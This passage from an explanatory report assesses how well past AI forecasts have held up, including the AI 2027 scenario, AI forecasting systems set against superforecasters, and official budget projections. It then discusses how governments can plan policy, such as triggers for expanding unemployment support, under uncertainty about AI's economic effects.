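| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 of the 35 claims were totally correct, a strong result for a story that, by Nardo's account, Kokotajlo wrote alone over a weekend workshop. A year before ChatGPT existed, he foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He wrongly expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps. The share of wrong claims rose from a ninth to almost a third over the three years, but with so few claims, the increase could be chance.

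Kokotajlo said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he had written down the most plausible continuation of each year, without being confident of every detail. His forecast can't be given a Brier score, which requires a probability for each claim. A forecaster who was 50 percent sure of each claim could have written the same story as one who was 95 percent sure.

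The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The 65 percent figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. It comes from grouping them into categories first, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. At 84 percent, a year of the scenario takes about 14 months.

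Some of the grades also compare one estimate with another, because nobody can directly observe quantities such as how much AI speeds up work at the leading companies. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the low grade for this speed-up came mostly from a revised estimate of how large it already was, and less from how fast it was growing.

Other checks have been more favourable to the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events predicted for August 2025 had happened by September. FutureSearch's forecasters studied the project's models before publication and expected slower progress, but a year later FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked close to reality. According to Todd, the project's own estimate of the pace of progress relative to the scenario had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026.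 The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

All of this concerns the scenario's opening, which mostly extends existing trends. AI 2027 is famous for what it describes next, an explosion of research by AI that leads to superintelligence. Nothing that has happened so far can settle whether that part is right.

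### Jobs, GDP and the short wait

Predictions of rapid change at work have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had outcomes by September. The only correct one was that AI would win Olympiad gold. The site lists the other four as wrong. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year.

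The site deliberately selects "the loudest public predictions", so its success rate of one in five doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general. Some of the failed predictions may also have been wrong only about timing. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. Delays of that length don't account for the prediction about radiologists, which is at least five years late. That prediction illustrates how forecasters can be too quick to infer what a hospital will do with its staff from what AI can do with an image.

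The 421 forecasters surveyed for 2025 made a similar mistake about politics. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Some expected job losses to alarm the public.

Most forecasts underestimated how fast AI's capabilities, revenue and use at work would grow. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

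That success might reflect an understanding of how slowly economies change, or it might only mean that not enough time has passed. Suppose an optimist gives AI an even chance of transforming the economy by 2035, but only a 3 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2026. A sceptic thinks it will never happen. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the optimist's Brier score is 0.0009 and the sceptic's is 0. Both scores are excellent, and the difference between them is too small to show who is right about 2035.

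Forecasters who expected little economic change did better than anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2025, and they deserve some credit for resisting the common assumption that impressive AI must quickly change the economy. But an algorithm that assumed no change would have done as well. Many of these forecasters also expected AI to be much weaker than it now is. Their economic forecasts may have been right partly because they also overestimated the effects of any given level of AI, and the two errors cancelled out.

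In early 2026, LEAP's economists raised their estimates of AI progress without raising their main growth forecast. This is some evidence that suggests their caution about growth doesn't depend on expecting weak AI. The early 2030s will be a much better test of whether that caution is justified than 2026 has been.

Forecasts of smaller changes can provide evidence sooner. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that people with no more than a year's experience would remain about 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040. The share was 15 percent in 2023. Since it halved within about two years, it might well change again, so the forecast is bold. Researchers can check it every year.

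### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might be better than people at forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about the near future and compares them with superforecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

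The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably already matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked slightly above them on market questions. The institute added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that it had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024.

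In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the benchmark's human scores come from a single round. People worked largely alone in that round and had little chance to update their answers, although research shows that superforecasters do best in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The benchmark gives every forecaster the market's recent price, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, which Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten.

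*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared more than 400,000 market forecasts on ForecastBench with the market prices given in the questions. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50 percent scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and repeating the market price would have scored about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The two that came closest to doing so were the Cassi system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6. Some of the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing a price and 68.1 with one, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it.

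This undermines both sides' use of the leaderboard. Most AI systems on it add nothing to the market's judgement, but the human lead was fragile too. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that lead as 80.3 to 75.8. The superforecasters' score later fell by 4.7 points, though their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool. Their market score is also based on only 57 questions.

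Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer new questions at about the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26, far too close to zero to show a difference. The professionals no longer have the large lead that Good Judgment's article cited, though four of the ten still beat every individual bot.

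The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at short-range forecasting. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with an AI forecasting company. It is unclear whether AI will become much better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that it will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance.

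Parity on such questions doesn't carry over to forecasts of general AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution within months. Long-range questions also have no well-traded market price for an AI system to use. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, they answered 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement shows only that they reason alike, because nobody can check their accuracy for another 14 years.

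One clear advantage of AI forecasters is that they are cheap. One of those answers took five minutes and cost $8, so a government could ask about hundreds of policies and conditions instead of a handful. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. For example, if unemployment tends to be high in countries that tax automation, the tax may be a response to job losses rather than their cause. To find out whether AI systems can tell the difference, the institute is testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with a single decision changed.

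## How official forecasters and planners deal with the uncertainty

Governments have to set budgets before anyone can reliably forecast AI's effects. Finance ministries need a growth figure every year to estimate tax revenue, and the official figures now assume that AI will raise growth slightly.

### AI in official forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, forecast in February that productivity would grow faster as generative AI spreads, supporting the economy as early as 2027 (CBO 2026). The assumed boost is 0.1 percentage points, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Applied every year until 2036, it would raise output by about 1 percent, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies. With less immigration, CBO still expects the economy to grow by only 1.8 percent a year, while the administration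 expects 3.0 percent. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 percent larger under the administration's forecast than under CBO's.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes twice as much. In its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, out of total growth of 1.1 percent in 2031. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) cites outside estimates from under 0.2 to 0.8 points, and the lower ones assume that AI affects fewer tasks. The OBR's central figure is near the bottom of that range. This may be partly because the OBR expected most of any gain to be more than five years away, as Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports.

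A CBO workbook lets anyone enter a different rate of productivity growth and see the effect on the budget, and OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) sets out scenarios alongside its central forecast. Both vary overall productivity growth without isolating the effect of AI.

In its July 2026 update, the International Monetary Fund counts AI as a current source of growth. According to the OBR's summary, the growth and adoption of AI gave the technology sector momentum that partly offset higher energy prices. The OBR, drawing on the IMF's forecast, expects the world economy to grow by 3.0 percent in 2026. A boost from current spending on AI provides little evidence about productivity in 2035, and it could reverse if companies stopped building data centres.

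Central banks have to decide what AI means for interest rates. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reported in February that Kevin Warsh, then nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, shared the administration's view that AI's expected productivity boost justified lower rates. If AI lets firms produce more at lower cost, inflation should fall, and the central bank can cut rates. But data centres add to demand years before AI adds much to supply, and by the Ramsey rule, expected growth pushes real rates up. Warsh was making a policy argument, not a Federal Reserve forecast, but his argument shows that a central bank needs to know when the gains will come as well as how large they will be.

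### What half a point of growth does to public debt

Small differences in productivity growth compound into large differences in debt. CRFB's *CBO Economic Forecast Sees Major Headwinds Facing Growth* cites an older CBO estimate that American debt in 2047 would be 127 percent of GDP if total factor productivity grew half a point a year faster than expected, and 176 percent if it grew half a point slower. Half a point in either direction therefore changed projected debt by about 25 percent of GDP after three decades.

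Faster growth raises tax revenue and makes a given debt smaller relative to the economy. It also tends to raise interest rates, which offsets part of the gain. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* gives a later CBO estimate for slower growth. If productivity growth were half a percentage point slower, interest rates would be half a percentage point lower, but debt would still reach 211 percent of GDP in 2054.

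If AI adds nothing to productivity, CBO's ten-year budget projection will be only slightly off. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* calculates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, deficits between 2025 and 2034 would rise by $304 billion, or 1.5 percent of the $20 trillion total.

Britain has less room for error. The OBR calculated in 2025 that productivity growth half a percentage point lower could raise borrowing by about £40 billion by 2030-31, while growth half a point higher could reduce it by £50 billion. Its latest central forecast for borrowing that year is £67 billion. At the same ratio, losing the 0.2 points from AI would raise borrowing by up to £16 billion, though probably by less because the boost builds up gradually. The government is on course to meet its main budget target for 2029-30 by a margin of £15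 billion, so AI's contribution could help decide whether it meets it.

Over 50 years, the effect on debt depends mostly on whether governments spend the extra revenue. In the OBR's July projections, an extra 0.3 percentage points of total factor productivity growth lowers debt in 2075-76 by about 120 percent of GDP if governments don't spend it. If spending instead keeps pace with GDP, as it broadly has for the past 50 years, debt is only slightly lower. Predicting that AI will pay off the national debt therefore means predicting government spending as much as technology.

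### Why budget rules need a single forecast

The British target requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029-30, so checking whether a plan meets it requires a specific forecast for that year. A single baseline also lets legislators compare the costs of different bills on the same assumptions. If an independent office chooses the baseline, ministers can't make a tax cut look affordable by assuming that AI will raise incomes.

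The OBR says its task demands "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes". It puts the chance of meeting the target at 56 percent. Since 2010, half of its borrowing forecasts three years ahead have missed by more than £34 billion, over twice the current margin. It has repeatedly been too optimistic about productivity, and its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* describes how it cut its medium-term growth assumption from about 2.2 to 1.25 percent over ten years. Estimates of past productivity growth are uncertain too. In September, Britain's statistics office raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year, a revision three times as large as the assumed boost from AI.

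The OBR shows uncertainty by drawing bands around its forecasts, based on the size of its past errors. This works if future surprises resemble earlier ones. No past error came from AI that could do most human work, so the bands leave almost no room for it. The OBR's long-term productivity scenarios are also based on history. In the optimistic one, productivity grows about as fast as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and GDP ends up 17 percent above the baseline after 50 years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 32 percent in six years.

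A central forecast can be sound and still leave out the outcome that matters most. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of costing the government £200 billion in lost income tax and higher unemployment benefits, and otherwise costs it nothing. The median forecast is zero, so a government that plans only for the median will set nothing aside, even though the average cost is £20 billion.

### Testing policies against several futures

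Scenario planning starts from a decision, such as how to pay for pensions over the next 20 years. Officials list the uncertainties that could ruin the plan, then combine them into a few consistent futures and work out how the plan would fare in each. They also identify early signs that would show which future was arriving.

Growiec and colleagues compare income-sharing policies across scenarios in which AI remains a tool, fully automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them. In their scenarios, wages keep a large share of national income if AI remains a tool, but nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital if AI automates every essential task.

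A pension system that relies on a payroll tax would do well in the first case and badly in the last. If wages are 60 percent of national income, a 20 percent payroll tax raises 12 percent of national income. If the wage share falls to 15 percent, the same tax raises 3 percent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that full automation would call for giving everyone either a share of capital or a basic income funded by taxing capital. The OBR notes a milder version of the problem, in which AI moves income from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less.

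Scenarios like these show which policies would fail and under what conditions, but they don't include probabilities, so a finance ministry can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for each. Robust decision-making, a method from RAND, is meant to help planners make that choice without an agreed forecast. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and calculate its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. They then look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, revise the policy to address them, and run the simulations again.

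The following table gives a small example of this for programmes to support displaced workers. The figures are invented and show total costs in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers who get no help.

| Policy | Little displacement | Gradual displacement | Rapid displacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Large permanent programme | 30 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
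| Small programme that can expand | 5 | 15 | 55 | 15 |

If displacement is rapid, the large programme is best at £40 billion, so having no programme has a regret of £60 billion. The expandable programme is best only if displacement is gradual, but it is never more than £15 billion worse than the best choice.

The method also makes disagreements about probability easier to handle. If gradual displacement has a 10 percent chance, the expandable programme costs less on average than no programme once the chance of rapid displacement exceeds 8 percent. An official who puts that chance at 15 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent can agree on the policy without settling their dispute. Someone who puts it at 2 percent will still object. The result also depends on the costs and on which futures the analysts thought to include.

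### Support that expands automatically

An expandable programme needs a rule for when to expand, which a legislature can write in advance so that help arrives without a new political fight. For example, a law could extend unemployment benefit from 26 weeks to 52 when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 6 percent.

Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and AI raises it by 0.3 points every month from January. The monthly rate passes 6 percent in July, but the three-month average doesn't pass it until August. Statisticians publish the August figure in early September, and benefit offices need two months to change their systems, so the first extended payments go out in November. People who lost their jobs at the start of January ran out of benefits in early July, so they go four months without support even though the rule worked as intended.

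A threshold of 5 percent for a single month would be faster. Unemployment would cross it in April, and payments could start in early July, just as the first people ran out. But CBO expects American unemployment to reach 4.6 percent in 2026 anyway, and the OBR expects the British rate to average 5.0 percent in 2026 and 2027, so Britain could reach the threshold even if AI had no effect on unemployment.

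The indicator can also miss job losses, because people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 96 people in a labour force of 100 are employed and AI displaces five of them, one might look for another job while the other four give up. Unemployment would then be 5 out of a labour force of 96, or 5.2 percent, which is below the 6 percent threshold even though more than a twentieth of the jobs have gone. If all five had looked for work, the rate would have been 9 percent. A national figure can also hide losses concentrated among young people in a few occupations.

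The case for the flexible policy depends on its trigger working. If either failure stopped the small programme from expanding, it could cost £95 billion under rapid displacement instead of £55 billion. Its largest regret would rise from £15 billion to £55 billion, and the large permanent programme would become the safer choice.

Adding other indicators, such as weekly benefit claims and the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, would help catch a crisis, but each one would also make a false alarm more likely. Measures of AI use would make poor triggers for now. A law set to take effect once 15 percent of American firms used AI would have done so in 2025 just because the Census Bureau reworded its question.

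False alarms do less harm when the policy response is useful whatever caused the job losses. Longer unemployment benefits help people who lose their jobs because of high energy prices as much as people replaced by AI. An automation tax with the same trigger would be a mistake in an energy crisis, because it would make investment more expensive during a downturn that AI didn't cause.

### Acting before the effects are known

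In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer early, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, while few firms use AI for bookkeeping, a government could cheaply require every system to keep a record that a human can check, but it wouldn't know which errors people would need the record to find. Ten years later, those errors would be clear, but firms might have built their accounts around systems that keep no such record.

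Waiting can weaken a government's ability to act as well as delay its response, which adds to the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues. Late action is sometimes still possible, as when governments required seat belts long after cars had become common. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which favours rules with review dates and programmes that can shrink as well as grow.

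In July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab released an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, as did some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the letter, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It describes both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible, and calls for leaders to steer AI towards complementing people.

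The letter is four sentences long and doesn't claim that any of this is likely, so even an economist who expects modest growth and thinks rapid AI progress is unlikely could sign it without contradiction. The signatures are good evidence that many eminent economists take a transformation seriously, but they don't show how likely the signers think it is or how many other economists would have refused to sign.

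The argument for acting now depends on a real chance of rapid change and on late preparation being more harmful than early preparation, so it doesn't need a confident forecast. The OBR's July report shows how expensive delay can be. To bring British debt in 2075-76 back to 95 percent of GDP, the government would have to improve its annual budget balance by 3.8 percent of GDP if it acted in 2031-32, but by 8 percent if it waited until the early 2050s. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the pressure on British debt comes largely from an ageing population, which demographers can forecast. Early action on AI could address the wrong problem. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, left out the models behind chatbots.

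Supporters of waiting can also point out that AI's measured effects on jobs are still small, and that a few more years of data should rule out some scenarios. The letter names no policy, so "act now" could mean collecting better statistics or taxing every data centre. Economists who agree that the matter is urgent may disagree about what to do, as they do about a job guarantee.

Whether to wait for clear evidence depends on how long a measure takes to prepare compared with how much warning the government will get. If a new benefit system takes two years to build and unemployment could surge within one, a government that waits will be too late even with a perfect indicator. Building the system early costs relatively little if the surge never comes. The case for an automation tax now is much weaker, because a legislature could pass one fairly quickly and the tax would discourage useful investment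 if mass displacement never happened. But the companies that would pay the tax may be much richer and harder to oppose by the time the evidence is clear.
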